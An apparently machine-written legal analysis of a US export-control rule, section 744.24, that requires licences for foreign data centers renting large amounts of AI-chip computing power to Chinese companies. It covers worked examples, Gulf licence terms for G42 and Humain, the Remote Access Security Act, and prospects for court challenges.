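Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 500 H100s from an independent Malaysian operator, which installed them in 2025. The company has access to about 7.9 million TPP (500 × 15,800). This is below the threshold, so section 744.24 does not require the operator to get a licence for the rental.

If the operator took on another Chinese tenant with 400 H100s, the two tenants' total would be about 14.2 million TPP. The operator would then need a licence if it has to combine them.

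It would also change if the operator replaced the 500 H100s with 500 B200s, which have a combined TPP of 18 million. The Shanghai company alone would then be over the threshold. The supplier would need a licence to send the new chips to Malaysia in any case, and it would have to consider the Chinese tenant in its application. Operators that set limits for their tenants should therefore set them in TPP, not in number of chips.

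### One tenant at two linked sites

An operator rents a Chinese company 450 H100s in Johor and another 450 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Each site provides about 7.1 million TPP, and together they provide 14.2 million.

The two sites are linked if the operator's software treats them as one pool, moving jobs between them and keeping copies of the data at both. In that case, the operator needs a licence. If it had filled the Johor site first, the Batam contract would have taken it over the threshold. But the chips in Johor would also now be in a linked data center that provides too much computing power to a Chinese company. The operator has arguably made one transfer in Malaysia and another in Indonesia, so it should probably cover both in its application.

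If the sites have separate software, storage and contracts, they are probably not linked, and the operator is below the threshold at each. This is true even if the tenant uses both for the same project. The case is harder if the tenant connects the sites with its own software, because they would then share work in much the way the definition describes, but the operator might not know. As described, the definition also does not require a common owner, so in principle a tenant could link the data centers of two operators that don't know of each other. BIS would struggle to show that either operator had knowledge.

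### A Chinese tenant behind a Singaporean shell

A company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s, with a total of 15.8 million TPP. It belongs to a company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a technology company in Shanghai. The operator needs a licence if it knows that the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even though the customer is registered in Singapore.

If the operator asked about the owners, checked the company registers and received convincing but false documents, it would not have had knowledge when the rental began, so it would not have broken section 744.24. If it never asked, even though the shell had no employees, no products and an unexplained $40 million to spend, BIS could infer that it was aware of a high probability.

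If the operator learns the truth six months later, the original rental should not become a violation, because the knowledge condition applies at the time of the transfer. But the operator could no longer renew or expand the rental without a licence, and BIS might argue that each further month of service is a new decision to use the chips for a restricted purpose. The safest course would be to suspend the tenant and ask BIS.

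If the Singaporean company has no Chinese owners and resells the computing power to a customer in Shanghai, the headquarters test would not apply to the reseller. The words "direct or indirect access" still cover the arrangement, so the operator needs a licence if it knows who the final customer is.

Selling chips to the shell could be riskier than renting them to it. Hogan Lovells reads the requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies to mean that a supplier can be liable even if it did not know about the shell's parent. An operator that rents chips to the shell is liable under section 744.24 only if it acts with knowledge.

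### A Gulf operator that takes a Chinese tenant after delivery

An operator in Dubai gets a US licence, buys 1,000 B200s and rents them to local banks and hospitals. A year later, some customers leave, and the operator rents 400 of the chips, with a combined TPP of 14.4 million, to a company in Beijing.

The operator needs a new licence because the chips' end use has changed to one that section 744.24 restricts, even though no hardware has moved, neither party is American and the original shipment was lawful. It needs the licence before the Beijing company gets access. The manufacturer is not responsible if it had no knowledge of the new tenant when it shipped the servers.

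If the operator instead began with 200 chips for the Beijing company, it would be at 7.2 million TPP and would not yet need a licence under this section. It would need one before adding the 134th additional chip. A cloud company that lets customers add capacity automatically therefore needs software that identifies which customers are Chinese and stops them before they add capacity that would require a licence.

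If the operator had promised the chips to the Beijing company before delivery and the manufacturer knew this, the manufacturer would need a licence that covered the Chinese tenant. A licence to supply a data center for banks and hospitals would probably not be enough. The operator's first licence might also prohibit Chinese tenants, even below the threshold.

### What the rule leaves out

A Chinese company can still rent chips from several operators, staying below the threshold at each. Five unconnected data centers with 700 H100s each would give it 3,500 chips without any operator exceeding 12,000,000 TPP. Training one large model this way would be hard because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but the company can easily run copies of a trained model at separate sites to answer users' questions. The threshold therefore hinders training more than running models, although BIS says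 it is concerned about both.

Data centers inside the United States also appear to be outside section 744.24. If an American company installs servers in Virginia and rents them to a company in Shanghai, it has not exported or reexported them. Nor has it made an in-country transfer, which can take place only in a foreign country. Oddly, a Chinese company may therefore be able to rent a cluster in Virginia more freely than one in Johor. BIS says it aims to prevent circumvention through "data centers in third countries". Tan's point about US intelligence may explain why BIS was less worried about domestic rentals, since the US government can watch such tenants more closely at home.

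The headquarters test does not cover companies that have really moved their headquarters. If the founders of a Chinese start-up transfer its management and parent company to Singapore, it is no longer headquartered in China, even if many of its engineers and customers are still there. An operator would have to decide whether the move was genuine, and the rule contains little guidance on how to do so.

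The rule does not control a trained model either, because BIS removed the entry for model weights. If a Chinese company trains a model lawfully in Malaysia, whether below the threshold or under a licence, section 744.24 does not stop the company from downloading the model to Shanghai. A licence could include a condition on such a download.

It is less clear whether the rule covers access to a finished model. Suppose a Singaporean developer runs its own model on 2,000 H100s and sells answers to a large Chinese bank. The bank controls what the chips compute only through the questions it sends, so it seems a stretch to say it has access to computing power. But "indirect access" is a broad phrase, and if the bank's questions kept most of the chips busy, BIS could argue that the developer was providing computing power for it. Such a developer would have good reason to ask BIS for clarification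 before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

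## How do licence terms and state agreements bind operators, as in the Gulf?

The United States can also bind an operator by setting conditions on the sale of chips to it. If an operator has agreed not to rent to Chinese companies, BIS does not have to show that renting to them is a transfer. But BIS can attach conditions only where a shipment needs a licence. Shipments to the Gulf monarchies have needed one since November 2023, so BIS could set terms about tenants in Abu Dhabi at a time when it could not do so in Malaysia or Singapore.

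### How a licence binds a company that did not apply for it

The seller usually applies for the licence, so the operator may never deal with BIS. Section 750.7 of the EAR makes the licensee responsible for the licence's conditions, except those directed at someone else in the transaction. The licensee must tell that party in writing which conditions apply to it, and BIS can require a signed acknowledgement. General Prohibition Nine forbids anyone to violate the terms of a licence. An operator in Riyadh can therefore break US law by breaching a condition in an American server maker's licence.

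Suppose the licence covers 1,000 B200s and forbids the Riyadh operator to rent to companies headquartered in China. A year after delivery, the operator rents 100 of the chips to a company in Shanghai. Their combined TPP is 3.6 million, below the 12 million threshold, so section 744.24 does not require a licence for the rental. The operator has still breached the licence condition. The server maker probably has not, unless it knew about the rental or had its own duty to check the tenants.

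Who is bound depends on the condition's wording. If the condition instead required the server maker to confirm every six months that the operator had no Chinese tenants, the duty would fall on the server maker. The operator would be bound mainly by its promises in the sales contract, to which BIS is not a party. It could still violate the EAR by lying to the server maker, because the regulations prohibit false statements to BIS even when they are made through another company.

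BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice. Losing a licence hurts an operator that is waiting for most of its chips far more than one that already has them all. If an operator breaches the licence terms for chips already delivered, BIS could seek penalties, and General Prohibition Ten could bar suppliers who know about the breach from servicing the servers.

Under section 750.7, a foreign buyer that agreed to licence conditions is generally free of them once the same items can be shipped to it without a licence, so the conditions can end while the chips are still in use.

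### Preapproved data centers

In October 2024, BIS gave operators a way to deal directly with the US government. Its existing "validated end user" programme let approved companies in China and India receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the programme to data centers in any country where AI chips needed a licence, except countries in Group D:5.

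An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented this. It also had to describe its security, its dealings with blacklisted companies, how it controlled tenants' access and how much computing power each use would need. Its national government had to give the United States assurances about the safe use of the chips.

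BIS would then tailor the conditions to the operator. Its examples included banning access by people working for "entities and/or countries of concern" and denying such entities or countries computing power above "prohibited thresholds", for which BIS did not publish a number. Approved operators also had to let US officials inspect their records on site and report every six months on their chips, their customers and how each customer used the computing power. BIS could suspend or revoke the status, in whole or in part.

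The programme is also some evidence that the old law did not treat an ordinary rental as a transfer. The programme prohibited in-country transfers, except between an operator's own approved sites, but it was plainly meant to include cloud providers with tenants. Those providers could hardly have used it if renting to a tenant had counted as a transfer.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made such conditions much more common, because it required licences worldwide. Under the rule's official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the agency would have judged applications by the destination, the computing power and the security requirements that the recipient accepted. The rule also split approved data center operators into "universal" and "national" validated end users, with baseline security duties from January 2026,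 according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Operators would also have had to make certifications about cloud access, though Tan describes the rule's steps in this area as limited. BIS never enforced the rule, including these certifications.

### What a Chinese buyer has to promise

BIS set out much more detailed terms on remote users in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China case by case. The seller has to make a set of certifications, relying on the buyer for much of the information. As BIS wrote them, the terms on remote use are:

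- Nobody on the Entity List, and no military or military-intelligence user, will get remote access to the chips.
- The seller will give BIS a description of the buyer's procedures for screening customers.
- The seller will list any intended cloud customers in China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, or with a headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees.
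- It will not give the barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips, even indirectly.

These terms are meant to keep the chips from China's military, intelligence services and blacklisted companies. They do not bar Chinese companies in general, since the buyers are themselves in China. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s for use in Shanghai also accepts a restriction on trained models that a tenant in Johor may not face.

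Certification is weak because the seller vouches for a buyer it cannot easily monitor. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of the certifications, but doing so would be difficult inside a Chinese data center. It is also unclear how far a certification binds the buyer after delivery, unless BIS repeats it as a condition of the licence.

### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year until 2027, and that the plan had raised fears that Chinese entities would obtain American hardware. Press reports at the time said a fifth of the chips would go to G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, and the rest to US companies in the UAE.

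That split matters because a US company must obey US law whatever chips it uses, so Washington depends less on controlling the hardware. But the framework is an agreement between governments and does not itself bind G42. It affects the company through US decisions on chips and any orders from the Emirati government. Its full text does not appear to be public.

G42 reportedly missed out on the first exports under the deal. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), a spokesperson argued that the company had the protocols to house and own the chips safely. On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s, or the equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, a government-backed company in Saudi Arabia. Each allocation totals about 2.1 billion TPP, or 175 times the threshold in the later remote access rule.

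The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS would monitor compliance and was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements, so the two sides had apparently not finished discussing them.

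Some of what G42 did to satisfy Washington is known. It removed equipment made by the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei in connection with a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. In February 2026, it built monitoring that meets US specifications into its data centers, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. After officials met in March, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged progress on what G42 calls its Regulated Technology Environment. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) adds that G42 and its US partners were exploring a "common operating picture", which usually means a shared, current view of information.

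### The July 2026 approvals

On 10 July 2026, BIS largely replaced licences with a list of approved buyers in the UAE. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the following can receive advanced computing items there without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
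- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other Emirati operators still need a licence or a place on the list. For the strongest chips, the licence requirement rested on a worldwide one that BIS repealed in November, but BIS presumably gave it a new basis, since it is unlikely to have meant to exempt every buyer in the UAE. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, another Emirati company, but Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) notes that MGX is not on the list.

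The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS says otherwise. BIS expects them to become US companies by then or apply again, but does not seem to explain what becoming a US company involves. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale might not be enough if BIS looks at where the company is headquartered. If G42 instead reincorporated in the United States, it would become a US person, and US law would apply to it directly as well as through the controls on its chips.

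The published rule has no special term on Chinese tenants. It requires the recipient and "all end users" to be on the approved list. That phrase probably refers to G42 and not its tenants, since otherwise G42 could not serve even an Emirati bank without a licence.

However, approval does not override the end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR. In July this made little difference to ordinary commercial rentals. Since 19 November, part 744 has included section 744.24, so G42 needs a licence to give Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 200 GB300s. Below that threshold, the published rules would apparently allow G42 to rent to Chinese companies.

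Licence-free access may also have weakened the conditions G42 accepted in November 2025. If the ordinary rule in section 750.7 applies, those conditions stopped binding G42 once it could receive the same chips without a licence. Its promises in other agreements might still bind it, and it has a strong reason to keep them anyway, because BIS will decide whether to renew its approval in 2027. But BIS would find it harder to punish a breach as a violation of the licence.

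*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that G42's licences had been contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official said the new system would prevent that debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the change. She cited reported concerns about diversion to China and said an Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had bought a stake in the Trump family's crypto company.

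### Saudi Arabia and the unpublished terms

Humain still depends more on licences. Saudi Arabia did not get the treatment the UAE received in July, so the conditions of November 2025 presumably still bind Humain. The company also needs many more approvals. On the day of the announcement, it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025), and the approved 35,000 are about 6% of that. A breach involving a few hundred chips could therefore put a much larger order at risk.

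Several of the most important terms for both companies are not public:

- whether they may rent to Chinese companies at all, and if so, how much computing power
- what the security and reporting requirements are
- what G42's monitoring system records, and what US officials can see
- what happens to delivered chips if a company breaks its terms or loses its approval

This is partly because ECRA generally keeps information about licence applications confidential. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) discusses publicizing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Publicizing them would help other operators know what to prepare and let outsiders judge whether "rigorous" is a fair description.

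The instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Published terms on remote users | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validated end user programme for data centers, October 2024 | Possible bans or limits for users of concern; customer reports every six months | Amended by the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has repealed |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Certifications on cloud access | Never enforced; mostly repealed |
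| G42 and Humain licences, November 2025 | None | Probably still binding on Humain; less clear for G42 |
| Rule on chip sales to China, January 2026 | Screening, a list of remote users, limits on sharing model weights | In force |
| UAE approvals, July 2026 | No special terms, but part 744 applies | In force; G42 and Core42 expire in April 2027 |

### Is consent better than a general rule?

An operator that has signed a condition cannot easily claim that it did not know what US law required, or that the United States had no authority to regulate its tenants. Conditions can also go beyond section 744.24 by banning small Chinese tenants, restricting what happens to a trained model, and giving US officials a right to inspect. Without that right, BIS would need the cooperation of the operator or the local government to inspect a data center in Abu Dhabi.

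The main drawback of a licence condition is that it covers only chips shipped under a licence. It does not automatically cover chips the operator already has, or those of a competitor that never needed a licence. Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not rent chips in Riyadh could rent them in Johor instead. Strict terms in the Gulf could therefore move rentals elsewhere without reducing them much. Section 744.24 is better in this respect because it applies to the chips worldwide.

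The terms also depend on bargaining. BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by its help against Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. These may be good reasons to favor an ally, but they are little evidence of whether G42 can screen its tenants. A small operator in Kuwait with better screening might get worse terms. Each side's leverage also changes over time, and an operator is most likely to comply while it still wants more chips.

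Tan observed in May 2026 that BIS had long been able to restrict rentals by foreign data centers through licence conditions but had not historically done so. This is probably fair for rentals outside China, though secrecy makes it hard to check, and the licences for G42 and Humain may well contain terms on tenants. BIS clearly used the power in its January 2026 rule, but only for chips going to China.

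Tan suggests that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. They may also have wanted to save the restriction for later, since the United States could threaten to use it only once, and using it early might push China to develop its own chips faster. Chinese customers earned US cloud companies money and might have given US intelligence agencies a view of their work, though this last reason applies less to foreign operators. In Southeast Asia, a simpler explanation is that BIS usually had no licence to attach conditions to.

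That changed on 19 November 2026, when most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries began to need a licence. Suppose an operator in Johor bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 and now wants 500 B200s. BIS could approve the new chips on condition that the operator screens every tenant in the data centre. If the operator then rented only its old H100s to an unscreened tenant, BIS could revoke the licence for any B200s not yet delivered. BIS could also argue that the operator had violated the licence, but the operator might reply that a licence for the new chips could not regulate the old ones.

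BIS has less opportunity to do this with American companies, because they can usually equip their own data centers in Malaysia without a licence, as the eight listed companies can in the UAE. These companies may end up running much of the computing power in both countries, but BIS has no licence in which to demand inspections or ban smaller Chinese tenants.

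## Does US statute give Commerce power over a rental abroad?

US statute probably lets the Commerce Department require a licence when a supplier ships chips knowing that a foreign operator will rent them to Chinese companies. Commerce's power to require one is less clear when the operator takes on the tenant after the chips arrive, and its power over the continuation of an existing rental looks weak. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) does not mention remote access. The House of Representatives has twice passed a bill to add it, but the Senate has not.

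### What the Act covers

ECRA's definitions (50 U.S.C. § 4801) closely match those in the EAR. An export or reexport "includes" the "shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States or between foreign countries. An in-country transfer "means a change in the end-use or end user of the item" within one foreign country.

Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person can also be an export or reexport. A tenant that logs in to run its own programs normally receives no technology or source code.

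The definition of "export" uses the word "includes," so it can cover kinds of export it doesn't list, and a government lawyer could argue that remote use is one of them. That argument would be weak, because every kind it lists involves sending an item somewhere or disclosing information. The definition of "in-country transfer" is closed because it uses "means," but it does not require the item to move.

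Section 4812 requires the President to control all three acts, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". Under section 4813, the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of "foreign persons and end-uses" that threaten national security and foreign policy, restricts the supply of controlled items to them, requires licences, and can take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) routinely cites these powers and presumably relies on them for the remote access rule too. It cited them in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a rule on a different subject from the same month.

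ECRA does not define "end-use", so much of the dispute is over whether supplying computing power to Chinese companies can be an end use of a chip.

### The case against the rule

When a data center operator in Johor signs a Chinese customer, no hardware moves, and the operator still runs a data center for paying customers. An opponent of the rule would say that only the customer has changed, and that BIS has relabelled the sale of a service as a new use of the seller's equipment.

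ECRA's treatment of services supports this argument. The Act lets the government control "activities", rather than movements of items, only when US persons carry them out and only for a short list of subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain related plants and projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Section 4813 mentions "the performance of services" only in connection with the weapons and nuclear items on that list. These provisions do not cover a Malaysian company renting out chips for a commercial chatbot, because the company is not a US person and the chatbot is not on the list, and either reason would be enough.

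These limits restrict BIS very little if it can avoid them by calling a service an end use of the equipment. On that reading, BIS could say that a Malaysian accountant who takes on a Chinese client has changed the end use of a laptop. Nobody expects BIS to do this, but a court would want to know what in the statute prevents it.

It is also unclear which end uses BIS may restrict. Section 4813 ties the list of dangerous end uses to a policy in section 4811, which covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programmes that could threaten the United States or its allies, and attacks on critical infrastructure. The remote access rule applies to a Chinese company's shopping assistant as well as to a weapons model, if the company has enough computing power. BIS justifies this in the rule by saying that the same computing power can train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and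 "targeted cyber-disruption", which mostly fits the policy. It also mentions "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation", which fit less well.

Finally, members of Congress have said that BIS lacks the power. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version of the remote access bill, said that "bad actors" can train AI models on chips under US jurisdiction and that BIS "has no authority to require a license", according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). If Congress had already given BIS this power in 2018, the bill would be partly unnecessary.

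### The case for the rule

BIS's position is easiest to defend for new shipments. Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sends 2,000 chips to Johor and knows that ByteDance will rent them. The chips cross a border, so this is a reexport on any reading. Section 4813 separately allows BIS to require licences for controlled items, and advanced chips are already controlled, so BIS may not need to rely on the list of dangerous end uses. Nor does it matter that the operator and ByteDance have signed a lease instead of a sale, because ECRA's controls apply "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction".

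BIS has also controlled end uses abroad for decades. Its rules on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses are older than ECRA, and Congress knew about this practice when it wrote "end-uses" into the Act. In 2022, BIS added an end-use rule for supercomputers in China.

When a tenant arrives after the chips are delivered, BIS has to rely on the definition of in-country transfer. If a Malaysian university buys a machine tool for teaching and later uses it to make missile parts, the end use has changed, even though nobody has sold or moved the tool and the university is still the end user. ECRA plainly covers this case because it lists end use and end user as alternatives. BIS can argue that the end use has similarly changed when a cluster that used to host a bank's records now trains models for ByteDance. The rule regulates that change rather than the cloud service itself.

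The argument that a rental changes a chip's use works better for some rentals than for others. If an operator converts a whole cluster to training models for one Chinese company, it is natural to say that the chips have a new use. If a Chinese company joins hundreds of others on a shared cloud and runs the same kind of software, the chips do much the same work as before, and the main difference is the location of one customer's headquarters. BIS would be asking a court to accept that a customer's nationality can by itself change what a chip is used for. The argument is even harder to make for a rental that began in 2025 and has not changed since, because the statute requires "a change".

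The bill in Congress is weaker evidence against the rule than it first appears. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court warned that a later proposal that never became law is a particularly dangerous guide to what an earlier Congress meant. Existing law also hardly touches data centers inside the United States, which gives legislators another reason to want the bill. Six months before the rule, Tan thought that BIS already had authority over foreign data centers through licence conditions but had few tools for domestic ones.

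BIS seems likely to win on new shipments. It has a reasonable but contestable case on new tenants with large clusters of their own, and a weak one on unchanged rentals. The requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries is the safest part of the rule because it depends on destination rather than renting.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of this. The House passed one version, H.R. 8152, in September 2024 as part of a package of bills about China, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a revised version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0 that month, and the full House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026.

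McCormick and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a companion bill in the Senate, S. 3519, in December 2025, joined by one more senator from each party. In March 2026, the House bill was pending in the Senate Banking Committee. The Next Web reported in August that the Senate still had not passed the bill, and it does not appear to have done so since. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse.

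People often describe the bill as redefining "export", as Tan does. Latham & Watkins give a more precise account. The bill would add remote access to the acts that section 4812 tells the President to control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and would let the government license it. Under the bill's definition, remote access has these elements:

- A foreign person gets access to an item under US jurisdiction.
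- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent".
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

Under the bill, BIS would no longer have to show that an item had moved or that its use had changed. But the bill would not itself restrict any rental. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items and customers require a licence and how it would judge applications.

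The bill could cover more than chips. The 2024 version expressly included remote access to quantum computers. The Senate's version mentions training AI models that could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. BIS could apply the power much more broadly, for example to specialized software, or limit it to a few chips and customers.

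The bill differs from the November rule mainly in that it would cover data centers inside the United States. According to Tan, even selling chips to a foreign company's subsidiary is not an export under existing law if the subsidiary operates in the United States. Tan also warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones, and the November rule now creates this incentive.

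| Rental to a company in Shanghai | November rule | Remote Access Security Act, if BIS used it fully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 H100s in Johor, new tenant | Licence | Licence |
| 1,000 H100s in Johor, unchanged since 2025 | BIS demands a licence, but its power is doubtful | Licence |
| 500 H100s in Johor, no other Chinese tenants | No licence for the rental | Licence |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No licence | Licence |
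| Chips not subject to the EAR, in Johor | No licence | No licence |

The bill would also let BIS regulate the tenant, not just the party supplying the chips, because access itself would be the controlled act. It would cover negligence as well as the "knowledge" that section 744.24 requires, so BIS could demand more careful checks of who is behind a shell company.

The bill might still leave a gap inside the United States, because ECRA's definition of a foreign person excludes companies incorporated there. A Chinese company could set up a Delaware subsidiary and have it rent the chips in Virginia. If the subsidiary's engineers were American and worked in the United States, there might be no remote access by a foreign person, though there would be if an engineer in Shanghai used the subsidiary's account.

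The November rule may have made the bill less urgent for some of its supporters. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, had backed the bill because it "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing. He welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Neither McCormick's statement nor Moolenaar's is likely to decide a court case, but an operator could cite McCormick's to argue that Commerce lacked the power, and BIS could cite Moolenaar's "makes it clear" in reply, since a law that clarifies a power may only confirm that it already existed.

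### How could a company challenge the rule?

A company that objects to a federal regulation usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts strike down rules that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. Section 4821 exempts most of what BIS does under ECRA from this review and from the APA's requirement to take public comments first. An operator therefore cannot use the APA to argue that BIS chose 12,000,000 TPP without a good reason or that it should have taken comments first.

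The previous statute had a similar exemption, but according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, it also stated Congress's intent that, where practicable, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should publish new controls as proposals and allow "meaningful opportunity for public comment" before they took effect. Section 4821 has no such passage. It only requires the President to notify two congressional committees in advance. BIS is taking comments on the remote access rule, but it may not act on them soon. In November 2026, when BIS extended the suspension of its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies, it wrote that it had not considered the comments on that rule and would do so in later rulemakings.

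Despite the exemption, courts generally still hear claims that an agency has violated the Constitution. Such claims are of limited use to a Malaysian operator, because foreign companies acting abroad mostly cannot claim US constitutional rights. Nvidia or an American cloud company could claim those rights, but it would need a constitutional injury, and a lost sale is probably not enough.

A company can also claim that BIS acted "ultra vires", meaning outside its legal powers, but this claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not allow Commerce to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown a clear violation of the statute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court described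 ultra vires claims as a last resort that rarely succeeds. ECRA's phrase "any other action as is necessary" makes a clear violation especially hard to show.

An operator might do better to wait until BIS tries to punish it and argue that the rule was never valid. The National Academies, writing about the pre-2018 law, concluded that it was far easier to get a court to review Commerce's enforcement actions than its purely administrative decisions. This is probably still true to some extent. In a criminal case, for example, a judge would have to decide whether the defendant had broken a valid regulation. But the operator would have to risk breaking the rule first, and it might lose its supply of chips long before any court ruled.

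### Would a court defer to BIS?

Courts often used to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently, but BIS told the cloud industry in 2009 and 2014 that computing capacity was outside its rules.

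*Loper Bright* gives challengers only limited help. The Court accepted that Congress can leave some decisions to an agency, and deciding which end uses are a threat looks like one of them. In an ultra vires case, the challenger must also show that BIS clearly broke the statute, so a slightly better reading of "end-use" isn't enough. *Loper Bright* would matter more in an enforcement case, where the judge might have to choose the best reading.

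The government could also argue that *Chevron* deference survives for export controls, because *Loper Bright* relied on section 706 of the APA and ECRA exempts BIS from that section. This argument would probably fail, because the Court also relied on the traditional role of judges in interpreting the law, and no provision of ECRA requires them to defer to BIS.

A challenger might also invoke the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency statute allowing the President to "regulate" imports did not authorize tariffs, although the justices disagreed about whether they needed the doctrine to reach that result. The economic stakes here are also large, since the Southeast Asian data center market could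 exceed $30 billion by 2030, according to Tan. But BIS ordinarily licenses the supply of chips, so a court would find it harder to call this a new kind of power than it was with tariffs.

### The presumption against reaching abroad

US courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Congress did so in ECRA for reexports and in-country transfers, which by definition happen abroad, and the statute expressly covers foreign persons. An operator in Johor would almost certainly lose if it argued that ECRA could not apply to anything it did in Malaysia.

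The presumption could still help the operator in a narrower way. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court said that a statute that applies abroad in some respects does so only as far as its terms provide. The operator could accept that ECRA covers in-country transfers but argue that a court should not stretch "end-use" to cover a service between two foreign companies. This is one of the better arguments against the rule, particularly for shared clouds, though it has little force against a new shipment of chips.

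### Does it matter who wrote the rule?

ECRA gives the powers in section 4813 to the Secretary of Commerce, "in consultation with" the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". According to BIS, however, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote access rule.

A challenger could argue that Commerce never made the decision that Congress assigned to it. A loose precedent is *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate an immigration board's decision when regulations required the board to use its own judgment.

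ECRA is different, because the Secretary of Commerce acts "on behalf of the President". Section 4812 gives the underlying authority to the President, and section 4814 directs the President to rely on several departments in using it. If the President wanted the rule and the National Security Council relayed that instruction, Commerce could lawfully carry it out. BIS also issued the rule in its own name, and courts are normally reluctant to investigate whose idea a rule was within the government. The claim would be stronger if Treasury had acted without the President's approval, or if nobody had consulted the State, Defense or Energy departments. There is no public evidence of either.

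Who wrote the rule could matter more to how much weight a judge gives BIS's interpretation. A judge may defer to an agency's view of a technical statute partly because the agency has experience applying it. BIS has decades of experience with end uses and transfers, but if the Treasury wrote the rule, a challenger can argue that the rule does not reflect that experience.

### Lawsuits and legal opinion so far

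No lawsuit against the rule appears to have become public in its first weeks. Operators have some reason to wait, since BIS could still change the rule after the comment period and has not yet acted against anyone under it. Companies that need licences from BIS may also be reluctant to sue it. Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to consider raising concerns with the agency, directly or through trade associations.

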